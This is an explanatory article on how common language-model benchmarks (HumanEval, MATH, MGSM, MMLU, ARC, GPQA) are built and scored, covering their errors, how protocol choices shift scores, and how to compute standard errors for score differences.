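With greedy decoding, WizardCoder and Phind, two fine-tuned versions of the open model Code Llama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but scored higher than it on HumanEval+. The team presents this as a ranking error caused by HumanEval's weak tests. The evidence for WizardCoder is thin, since it beat ChatGPT by only two problems on HumanEval+. With random sampling, ChatGPT was ahead of WizardCoder and behind Phind on both versions, so the extra tests did not change their order. The drop in scores from HumanEval to HumanEval+ is much better supported than the change in ranking.

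The fine-tuned models also kept their advantage with the extra tests. With greedy decoding, both scored about 20 points higher than the plain CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval, and their lead was slightly larger on HumanEval+.

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, including ten with faulty logic. One function that should check dates rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets applied the limit for 30-day months to every month. None of the original tests included a date that would have exposed this error. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024), a study of the quality of coding benchmarks, also found an incorrect example in about 1.5% of HumanEval's prompts.

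Reading the programs seems to catch fewer bugs than running more tests. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval problems from six models, including 19 that had passed the tests, about 4% of all the solutions that passed. In Liu's experiment, the extra tests caught 16 of the 120 ChatGPT solutions that had passed, or 13%. The models differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

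### MATH: competition problems with one final answer

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME, and set aside 5,000 for testing. They wanted problems that require finding an approach and combining several steps, rather than applying a standard method.

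The MATH problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, based on the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The levels describe how hard a problem is for people compared with others in the same subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem can be easier than a level 5 precalculus problem. Diagrams appear as drawing code, which a model without vision can read.

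In one short problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles, which is one group, or marbles in two of the four colours, which makes six more, so the answer is 7.

The model puts its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and a program compares it with the stored answer. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the stored answers in a consistent format and had the program treat common variants such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. They thought these rules covered nearly all equivalent answers. Later users of MATH have written their own rules, which do not always agree. For example, the rule in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) misses some equivalent forms because it compares values only when both answers are plain numbers.

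The paper's human scores give only a rough idea of the difficulty. Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 random problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic errors, and each lost as many marks as not knowing how to start.

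No model in the paper scored above 6.9%. The team calculated that if the trend with model size continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Olmo 3 Think 7B has since reached 95.1% with 7 × 10⁹ parameters, so better training data and methods must account for much of the progress on MATH.

### How OpenAI drew the MATH-500 subset

Many developers report scores on MATH-500, a subset of 500 of the 5,000 test problems. The subset is a by-product of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions as right or wrong. They then trained a second model on these marks to recognise good solutions. They were collecting many solutions per problem and worried that 7,500 training problems would be too few, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept 500 for testing.

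MATH-500 is a uniform random sample of 500 problems from the 5,000 in the full MATH test, with a similar mix of subjects and difficulty levels. A model's score on it should therefore be close to its score on the full test, but with more random variation, since each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points.

Lightman and colleagues published their marked solutions, which include solutions to 4,500 of the original test problems, so a model trained on them can be fairly tested only on the remaining 500. Even those 500 may be in a model's training data, because people discuss MATH problems online. Researchers have rewritten some MATH problems to check for memorisation.

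### What the final answer leaves out

A program that compares only final answers ignores the reasoning before them. On the marble problem, a model could add the four colours to the three yellow marbles to get 7 and earn full marks, even though the reasoning is nonsense. In another MATH problem, the model must find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. It can solve the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7) to get 14, or it can try numbers until 14/35 works, which doesn't show that 14 is the only answer.

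For *ProcessBench* (2024), people checked model solutions with correct final answers and found at least one wrong step in 32.2% of those on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two tests with harder competition problems than MATH. The share on MATH was lower. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports that in solutions to olympiad problems, trial and error and "proof by example" were more common when the solution gave a final answer.

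Models with similar scores can also differ in how often their reasoning is valid. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges checked the reasoning behind correct final answers from several models on MathArena, a collection of recent competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but their shares of valid proofs differed significantly.

These figures come from models from 2025 or earlier, tested on problems harder than most in MATH, so they don't give an error rate for MATH today. They are still a reason for caution about training that rewards correct final answers. Such training makes lucky or poorly argued solutions more likely, just as it does sound ones, and you can't tell from the MATH score which kind has become more common.

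### MGSM: one set of problems in ten languages

MGSM's problems come from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 English word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write the problems and avoid reusing templates. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. The paper attributes the difficulty to both interpreting the question and working through the steps.

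Freda Shi and colleagues had professional translators put the first 250 problems of the GSM8K test set into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were native speakers and promised in writing not to use machine translation, according to *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). The stored answer to each problem is the same number in every language.

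The prompts for the German version of MGSM include a solved example that shows the format. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans with three balls in each. The question is "Wie viele Tennisbälle hat er jetzt?" ("How many tennis balls does he have now?"), and the answer is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. To get it, a model has to understand the German, work out which calculation the story describes, and do the arithmetic. It can reason in German or in another language.

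Shi and colleagues compared how well models solved the same problems when they reasoned in the language of the question, reasoned in English, or received the question translated into English by Google Translate. On the Telugu questions, GPT-3 scored 0.4%, 5.6% and 42.8% respectively. The arithmetic was the same each time, so the language caused nearly all of the additional failures on the untranslated questions. PaLM, a larger model from Google, scored 45.6%, 46.8% and 49.6%, so its errors had much less to do with Telugu.

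A change in a model's average MGSM score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without the scores for each language and for the English originals. If the model loses ten points in every language, including English, the likely cause is worse arithmetic or a change in the format of its answers. A loss only in Telugu or Bengali suggests a problem with how the model handles that language or writes numbers in it.

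### Errors in GSM8K and its translations

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K's problems had errors that made them unusable. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) set a stricter standard and rejected any question with an ambiguity or contradiction. It removed 26 of 300 sampled problems, or almost 9%, but elsewhere put GSM8K's error rate at 5%. In one rejected problem, a farmer has ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls".

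Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) at Google examined MGSM itself after noticing that strong models did surprisingly badly in French. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* reports serious mistakes in the test's professional translations. One question asks in English how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. In another, an orange that costs "5 less" than a watermelon costs five times less in the translation.

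Other faults were already in the original English questions and passed into every translation. One question about two salaries has a stored answer of $95,200, but its wording leads to about $99,077. In another, a man takes a minute and a half to peel each of 60 potatoes and five seconds to cut it, but the question doesn't specify whether the total should be in minutes or seconds. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English questions.

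The program that extracted the answers caused further errors. The team started with a version from Kaggle, a data science site. That version treated a full stop as a decimal point, so if a model answered a French question with "2.000", meaning two thousand, the program read it as 2. It also failed to recognise Bengali digits. The team wrote a better program, corrected the questions, and measured the effect of each change.

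| Model and language | Original | Better extraction only | Corrected questions only | Both | English, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 97.2% |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 99.6% |

GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Most of Gemma 3 27B's apparent weakness in Bengali came from the type of digits it used. But the two smaller models still did much worse in Swahili than in English after both corrections, so MGSM can detect real differences in performance between languages for models of the size people often fine-tune.

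The strongest models' scores are near-perfect partly because of how the team made the corrections. The team looked for faults in questions that most strong models had failed, then retranslated those questions with Gemini. If models still could not solve a question, the team repeated the process or reworded it. This may have made some questions easier. The method also misses faults that don't stop a model from finding the expected answer. In one German question, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models still gave the expected answer, and the team noticed the error only by reading the text.

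Similar errors occur in other translated tests. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Danish version of GSM8K that changes 2 miles to 3 km.

### What a wrong answer can mean

A wrong answer to any of the three sample problems can have several causes, and only some of them concern the ability people want to measure. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a study of step-by-step grading, separates conceptual errors, such as misreading the problem or applying the wrong formula, from calculation errors. An answer can also fail because of its format or language. The table gives invented examples of each.

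| Cause | HumanEval: odd numbers in even positions of [5, 8, 7, 1] | MATH: groups of two marbles | MGSM: Roger's tennis balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong idea | Adds all the odd numbers and returns 13 | Treats the yellow marbles as different and gets 15 | Adds two balls instead of two cans and gets 7 |
| Slip | Counts positions from 1 and returns 1 | Forgets the pair of yellow marbles and gets 6 | Calculates 5 + 6 = 12 |
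| Format error | Surrounds a correct function with explanations, which the tester runs as code | Writes "seven" without a box | Writes 11 in Bengali digits |
| Wrong language | Writes the function in JavaScript | Rarely matters, since the answer is usually a number or formula | Answers a German question in English, usually without losing marks |

Codex's mistakes on HumanEval include both wrong ideas and slips. Chen and colleagues printed eight attempts at a function that should return x if a number n is prime and y otherwise. Three of them checked whether n is divisible by x instead of whether n is prime. On another problem, which asked for a function that recognises primes, several attempts used the valid method of dividing by every smaller number from 2 upwards but wrongly counted 1 as prime. Both kinds of mistake score zero, although a programmer could fix the second with one line.

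Reading 20 or 30 of a model's failures from before and after fine-tuning can help explain a lower score. If the new failures are mostly correct answers in an unexpected format, a better extraction program may restore the score, but it won't if the ideas themselves are wrong.

The final column of the table also contains an error that MGSM doesn't count. A model that answers a Swahili question with an English explanation gets full marks if the final number is correct, even though the user may be unable to read the explanation. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025), a paper on training models to reason in the user's language, therefore reports language accuracy on MGSM separately from mathematical accuracy.

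### How much of each field do the tests cover?

Developers commonly list HumanEval under "coding", MATH under "mathematical reasoning" and MGSM under "multilingual reasoning". All three labels are much broader than the problems.

For *PythonSaga* (2024), five annotators sorted HumanEval's problems by programming concept and difficulty. Five basic concepts, such as mathematics and simple data structures, accounted for 72.1% of the problems. Of the roughly 37 concepts on the annotators' list, 14 did not appear, including trees, graphs and object-oriented programming. The annotators rated 84.8% of the problems easy and only one hard. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) adds that HumanEval does not test style, documentation or security and is unsuitable for judging the design of complex systems. HumanEval is more accurately described as a test of writing short Python functions from clear descriptions. A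 gain on it is only weak evidence that a model has become better at finding a bug in a large program that someone else wrote.

MATH covers more of mathematics than HumanEval does of programming, and its hardest problems are difficult for most adults. But it stops before calculus, and every problem has a short, known answer. It doesn't directly test proving statements, choosing good definitions or deciding how to describe a practical problem in equations, which make up much of mathematics. Its score is best read as the share of school competition problems on which a model reaches the right final answer.

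MGSM tests a narrow skill in many languages. Its 2,500 questions are translations of 250 arithmetic word problems, originally written in English, into ten other languages. A high score in Thai is good evidence that a model can follow a simple story in Thai and calculate with the numbers in it, but little evidence that it can write well in Thai, explain Thai law or follow a longer argument. The mathematics is also so easy for current models that even a perfect score in all ten languages would not show whether they can solve a MATH problem in any language but English.

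## How are the tests run, and how far does the scoring method move the result?

A test's questions are fixed, but the tester chooses the protocol, which covers the solved examples in the prompt, the wording around them, how the model picks its tokens, and the rules for marking the result. Changing the protocol has moved the same model's score by 15 points on MMLU and almost 30 on ARC. For comparison, the last training stage of Olmo 3 Think 7B changed its MATH, MMLU, HumanEval+ and GPQA scores by at most three points.

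### The usual protocol for each test

| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5, from the same subject | The probabilities of the letters A to D, or the letter the model writes |
| ARC | 25 on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, often 0 or 5 elsewhere | The probability of each answer's text, or of its letter |
| GPQA | None or a few | The letter at the end of a chain of thought |
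| MATH | 4 | The final answer of a written solution |
| MGSM | Up to 6, in the question's language or in English | The final number after written reasoning |
| HumanEval | None | Whether the program passes the unit tests |

Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five MMLU questions per subject as examples, so that every tester can use the same ones. The prompt names the subject, gives the examples and the new question, and ends with "Answer:". The tester then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. According to *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), these fixed examples have made MMLU results easier to reproduce than those of many other tests. Instruction-tuned models often get no examples. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, the guide to a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, recommends zero-shot prompts for them and 5-shot prompts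 for base models.

ARC dates from 2018, before few-shot prompting became common, and came without a protocol for it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI's GPT-3 team adapted ARC in 2020. The team put only the question in the prompt, without the options, and compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts. This is called the cloze format, while MMLU uses the letter format. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used the cloze format with 25 examples in the prompt on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered over 11,000 models from 2023 on and is now archived. The second version, from June 2024, included GPQA and MATH but not ARC.

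GPQA has no single standard prompt. Testers give the model either no examples or a few, and usually ask for a chain of thought. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that asking for a chain of thought did not consistently raise GPQA scores in earlier research, so testers can't assume it will produce a higher score.

The four MATH examples come from Google's *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which used them to prompt Minerva, a family of models fine-tuned on mathematical text. The researchers drew eight random problems from MATH, dropped those with drawing code, and kept four short enough to leave room for most test problems. Each example ends with a sentence that gives the final answer, followed by "I hope it is correct." The grading program searches the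 model's text for the same sentence, so the examples also show the model how to finish. The program then removes units and formatting and uses SymPy, an algebra program, to check whether answers written differently, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, are equal. Using SymPy raised the scores by about one point.

The way the model picks its tokens made a larger difference. Minerva 62B solved 26.5% of the MATH problems when it always took the most probable token, and 21.8% with moderately random sampling. When Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and took the most common final answer, it scored 42.0%. All three figures are without SymPy and use the same four examples, but the third requires far more computation.

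HumanEval prompts contain no solved problems. A base model may finish the requested function and go on to write another, so Chen and colleagues stopped the model when it began a new line with a word such as "def", "class" or "print". They also adjusted the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of 100 has to pass.

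### What the examples do for a base model

Solved examples keep a base model to the expected form of answer. Without them, the model can favor a different form. In Hugging Face's example, which uses a biology question from MMLU, the model gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three letters, but the most probable token was the word "Zygote".

Examples seem to help only models that already have some ability. In Hendrycks's tests, the largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU without examples and 43.9% with five. The smaller versions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing in both cases.

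The MGSM experiments show how much scores can depend on the choice of examples. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* reports results for Google's PaLM with six examples in the language of the question, six in English, or one in each of six common languages. In all three cases, the example solutions and the model's reasoning were in English.

| Language of the test questions | Examples in that language | Examples in six languages | Examples in English |
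|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.6% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Russian | 55.6% | 48.0% | 23.6% |
| Thai | 49.6% | 46.8% | 17.2% |
| Swahili | 44.4% | 43.6% | 24.8% |
| Average of ten languages and English | 51.3% | 48.7% | 34.7% |

Examples in the six common languages, none of which was Thai, raised PaLM's Thai score from 17.2% to 46.8%. The examples probably showed the model what to do with a question in another language, since they couldn't have taught it Thai and six short problems are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. A tester who used only English examples would have greatly underestimated how well PaLM could solve problems in Thai.

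The examples also determine whether a base model writes out its reasoning. PaLM averaged 18.6% when the examples contained only questions and final answers, and 48.1% when they also included reasoning in the language of the question.

### Three programs, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU scores for LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, were much lower than those in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the programs that ran the test. Hugging Face ran eight base models through three such programs, with five examples per prompt in each:

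- The original program from Hendrycks's team compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest.
- HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University, has the model generate its answer and checks whether it is the correct letter.
- The Language Model Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared the probabilities of whole answers in its version of January 2023.

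If the correct letter is the most probable of the four but a word such as "The" is more probable still, the original program marks the question correct and HELM marks it wrong. The old version of the harness multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer such as "B. carbon dioxide" and compares the result with those for the other three answers, so the wording of the answers also affects the score. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, describe this version slightly differently, as scoring the answer's text without the letter.

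| Model | Letter probabilities (original) | Generated letter (HELM) | Whole answers (old harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

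LLaMA-65B leads under the first two programs, but its score falls by about 15 points under the third. Falcon-40B's score falls by only 3 to 4 points, which puts it ahead. Someone who trained an exact copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the old harness could have compared its 48.8% with Meta's published score and wrongly concluded that the training had failed.

The first two programs agree to within 2.4 points, so after five examples these models must nearly always have written a letter. With identical prompts, the HELM score could never be higher, because a letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four letters. Yet five of the eight models score higher under HELM, so those differences must have another source, such as the prompts. HELM puts "Question:" before each question and adds an extra space to the first line, and the order of the examples may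 also have differed.

The third program lowers the scores of the strong models and raises those of the weakest. The three models at the bottom of the table do about as well as guessing when scored on letters, but get roughly a third of the questions right when scored on whole answers. Apparently they can identify some correct answers but can't match them to their letters.

Biderman and colleagues found the same pattern without examples in the prompt. Mistral 7B scored 58.6% on MMLU when scored on the answers' letters and 48.3% when scored on their texts, while Falcon-7B scored 25.4% on letters and 29.1% on texts. So no single method gives every model its highest score. After Hugging Face's comparison, contributors changed the harness to match the original program, so its MMLU scores from early 2023 are not comparable with later ones. Hugging Face also began to rerun the whole leaderboard.

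Scoring the letter a model generates has become more common since then, partly because testers can't see the probabilities of many commercial models. According to Inspect Evals, which uses this method, it lowers scores slightly because any output other than a valid letter counts as wrong. The drop can be much larger for instruction-tuned models that explain their answers before giving them.

### Adjusting for the length of the answers

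Comparing whole answers puts long ones at a disadvantage, because every additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. Suppose the question is why the Moon shines, and the model assigns these probabilities to two options:

- "Burning gas" has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so the total is 0.02.
- "Reflected light from the Sun" has five tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, so the total is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01.

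The tester would choose the burning gas, although every token of the correct answer is more probable than either token of the wrong one. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of each answer's total probability by its number of tokens. This gives ln(0.02)/2, about −1.96, for the burning gas and ln(0.01024)/5, about −0.92, for the reflected light. The reflected light scores higher, so the tester now chooses the correct answer.

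Models split text into tokens differently, so many testers divide an answer's log-probability by its number of characters instead of its number of tokens. Either method can unfairly favor a long answer whose later words are easy to predict from its first ones, such as "the United States of America".

A further method compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. It computes

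ln [ P(answer given the question) / P(answer given only "Answer:") ].

This helps if the correct answer is an unusual phrase. Suppose "bathtub" has a probability of 0.01 after the question and 0.001 without it, while "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 without it. The question makes "bathtub" 10 times more probable and "whirlpool bath" 200 times more probable, so the tester chooses "whirlpool bath". The formula is a form of PMI, which Clark and colleagues used in one of the two programs that selected ARC's Challenge set.

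Gu and colleagues compared four normalisation options, including none, on 15 base models. On ARC's Challenge set, the PMI method was best for two thirds of the models, and dividing by the number of characters was best for the rest. On the Easy set, dividing by characters was best for 13 of the 15. No method was best in every case, so a team that chose the best one for its model on each test would gain a small advantage over a team that used one method throughout. The letter format avoids this problem because each letter is normally a single token.

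### ARC with and without the options

In the cloze format, the model is given only the question and the tester scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, argues that this is the main reason the ARC Challenge set looked so difficult for modern models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% in this format and 93% when it was given all the options and the tester compared the scores of their letters.

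Some questions make little sense without their options. One asks which of several things most likely has the greatest mass, and one option is "puppy". That answer is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one is a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimates that 31% of the Challenge set and 21% of the Easy set need this kind of comparison. The estimates rest on one model's judgements, some of which are debatable.

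Such questions probably account for much of the 29-point difference, but not all of it. If the model had guessed on the 31% under separate scoring, and answered them as well as the rest once it saw the options, its score would have risen by 0.31 × (93 − 25), or about 21 points. The probability of an answer's text also depends on how common the phrase is and how many other ways there are to say it, and the letter format removes both influences.

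The way Clark and colleagues built the Challenge set may have made the effect stronger. They chose questions that two programs got wrong, and both programs scored each option separately, so the selection would favour questions on which separate scoring fails. This fits Borchmann's finding that the letter format helped much more on the Challenge set than on the Easy set, and shrank the gap between them by up to a factor of six.

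Testers often publish scores without saying which format they used. Gu and colleagues collected ARC Challenge scores for the same models from several sources and added their own. The table shows the scores for two of these models.

| Source of the score | Examples | Format | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | 49.4% | – |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4% | 60.2% |
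| Meta's Llama 3 model card | 25 | Letters | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | 5 | Letters | 67.3% | 79.3% |

Llama 2 13B scores ten points higher in the cloze format with 25 examples in the prompt, and another eight points higher with the switch to the letter format. In the letter format, scores are almost the same with 5 examples as with 25. The leaderboard's scores suggest that Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are about equally good, while Llama 3 8B is 11 points ahead in Meta's model card, even though both sources describe their test as 25-shot ARC Challenge.

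A change of format between two generations of a model can also look like progress. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of 35.5 points. Borchmann reran both models in both formats and concluded that Meta had used separate scoring for Llama 2 and letters for Llama 3. When both models were tested in the same format, the gain was 6.8 points with separate scoring and 11.7 points with letters. Most of the reported gain therefore came from the change of format, although Llama 3 was still clearly better. With letters, its error rate was 8.7%, compared with 20.4% for Llama 2.

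Borchmann recommends the letter format for almost all multiple-choice tests, since people also see all the options when they take an exam. However, the format lets a model eliminate options or exploit flaws in them. Balepur and colleagues found that models score well above chance on ARC even without seeing the question. Borchmann accepts that this could happen but considers the benefits greater.

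The letter format also fails for weak models. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC's Easy set in the cloze format and 26.5% with letters. They suggest that if letters had been standard from the start, researchers might have wrongly concluded that the model's training data was worthless. Models learn the format during base training. Gu and colleagues tested the base model OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU throughout its training. Its scores with letters stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze scores, which levelled off.

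### Attempts at a common standard

HELM MMLU is a public leaderboard for MMLU. According to Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, the HELM team gives each model the same five examples per subject, asks it every test question in all 57 subjects, and checks the letter it generates. The team publishes every prompt and answer. It could not keep the prompts completely identical, because Claude 2 models accepted only prompts in a dialogue format and Claude 3 models needed an instruction to answer with a single letter.

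Mai and Liang compared their results with the scores that developers had published for 25 models. For 16 of the 17 open-weight models, their score was within two points of the published one. The eight models available only through their developers' services all scored lower than reported, by 1.4 to 5 points. Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% instead of the reported 78.5%, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% instead of 86.4%. The developers may have used prompts that suited their models better, but outsiders can't check this if the prompts are secret.

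In one case, the protocol decided which model came first. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% with GPT-4's 5-shot score, which OpenAI had reported as 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's score came from a more elaborate method that used chains of thought. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary 5-shot prompt.

EleutherAI's harness covers many tests and lets the user choose among them. Each test has a default protocol in a short configuration file. Biderman and colleagues choose this default by looking first at what language model developers agree on, and then at the test's official program. A tester who names the task and the harness version gives others nearly everything they need to repeat the run. Even then, results can vary slightly with the number of questions the computer processes at once, as Hugging Face warns in its instructions for the second leaderboard.

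OLMES, a standard from Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, leaves fewer choices to the user. It specifies the exact prompt, a normalisation method for each test, and five hand-picked examples whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. It also puts a space before each option's letter, since many models treat "A" after a space and "A" at the start of a line as different tokens. When the team slightly changed the wording or the examples within these rules, the scores stayed stable.

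The standards still differ on some details, including how to average MMLU scores. The harness averages over questions, while OLMES averages over subjects. If a model gets 90% of 100 questions right in one subject and 50% of 1,500 in another, it scores 52.5% by the first method and 70% by the second. Biderman and colleagues say that the choice can change MMLU results by several points, but Gu and colleagues found that it usually makes little difference.

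OLMES tests every model in both answer formats and keeps the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which reports on a later family of models from the same institute, follows this rule. The rule is fair to weak and strong models alike, but it complicates comparisons between two versions of a model. On ARC Challenge under OLMES, the base model OLMo-7B scored 46.4% using the cloze format, and its successor OLMo-7B-0424 scored 66.9% using the letter format. The 20-point gain therefore combines better answers with a newly learned format. The same can happen when one version is fine-tuned, and reporting both formats for both versions would show it.

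The first version of OLMES covered only multiple-choice tests and base models. Gu and colleagues left written-answer tests, chains of thought and chat models' prompt formats for later work, so testers still had to rely on a harness's defaults or the conventions of earlier papers for HumanEval, MATH and MGSM.

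## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

Even under an identical protocol, a model's score would change somewhat if the test used different questions of the same kind. It can also change when someone reruns the test, because most models pick their tokens partly at random. A difference between two scores is good evidence of a difference in ability only if it is clearly larger than these chance variations.

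### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. Suppose a model would answer a share p of that supply correctly. A randomly drawn question then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, which gives a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n independent questions has a variance n times smaller, and the standard error is its square root:

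SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true score. For a model with a true score of 50% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.25/198), or 3.6 points, so the model will usually score between 43% and 57%.

| Test | Questions | SE at 50% | SE at 80% | SE at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
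| MATH | 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPQA, all questions | 448 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| MGSM, one language | 250 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. A two-point change therefore means a lot on MMLU and very little on HumanEval.

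The formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. If a model solves all 164 HumanEval problems, the formula gives an error of zero, although the model would surely fail some new problem. The formula also assumes random sampling, but Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand. And the choice of questions matters only to people who care how the model would do on other questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those particular questions.

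### Ten translations of the same problem

For all of MGSM (n = 2,500), the formula gives an error of only 0.8 points at a score of 80%. But the ten translations of a problem are not independent questions. A model that gets a problem wrong in German will often get it wrong in French too, so the French answer adds less information than an answer to a new problem would.

If a model's results on any two translations of a problem have correlation ρ, the variance of its average score is 1 + 9ρ times what the formula for independent questions gives. At ρ = 1, the model gets all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, so the test is only as precise as one with 250 independent questions. Miller calculated the standard error on MGSM results from Anthropic models and got 1.62 points when he grouped the translations, compared with 0.86 when he treated every question as independent. The ratio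 of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28, which makes MGSM about as precise as a test with 700 independent questions.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

When two models answer different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A model and its fine-tuned version normally answer the same questions, and both tend to succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones. Comparing them question by question removes much of the error that comes from the choice of questions, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference.

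Suppose a model solves 131 of the 164 HumanEval problems. After tuning, it solves 12 problems that it failed before and fails 8 that it solved before. The score rises from 79.9% to 82.3%, a gain of 2.4 points. If w is the number of fixed problems and l the number of broken ones, the paired standard error is

SE = √(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n = √(20 − 16/164) / 164 ≈ 2.7 points.

The unpaired formula would give a standard error of 4.3 points. Even with the smaller paired error, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 7.8, so the result is compatible with no change. The older sign test, which Wang shows is nearly equivalent, leads to the same conclusion. If each of the 20 changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. With 20 changes, the split must reach 15 to 5, a gain of 6.1 points, to be statistically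 significant at the usual 5% threshold. Six fixed problems and none broken would also pass that threshold, although the gain is only 3.7 points.

Published reports rarely include results for each question, so readers usually have only the two total scores. Wang's rule of thumb for this case, based on comparisons of over 100,000 pairs of models, is that on many tests the paired error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score. The table above can therefore be used for differences too. A change smaller than twice the figure in the table is weak evidence of a real difference, though closely related models often have smaller errors than the rule suggests.

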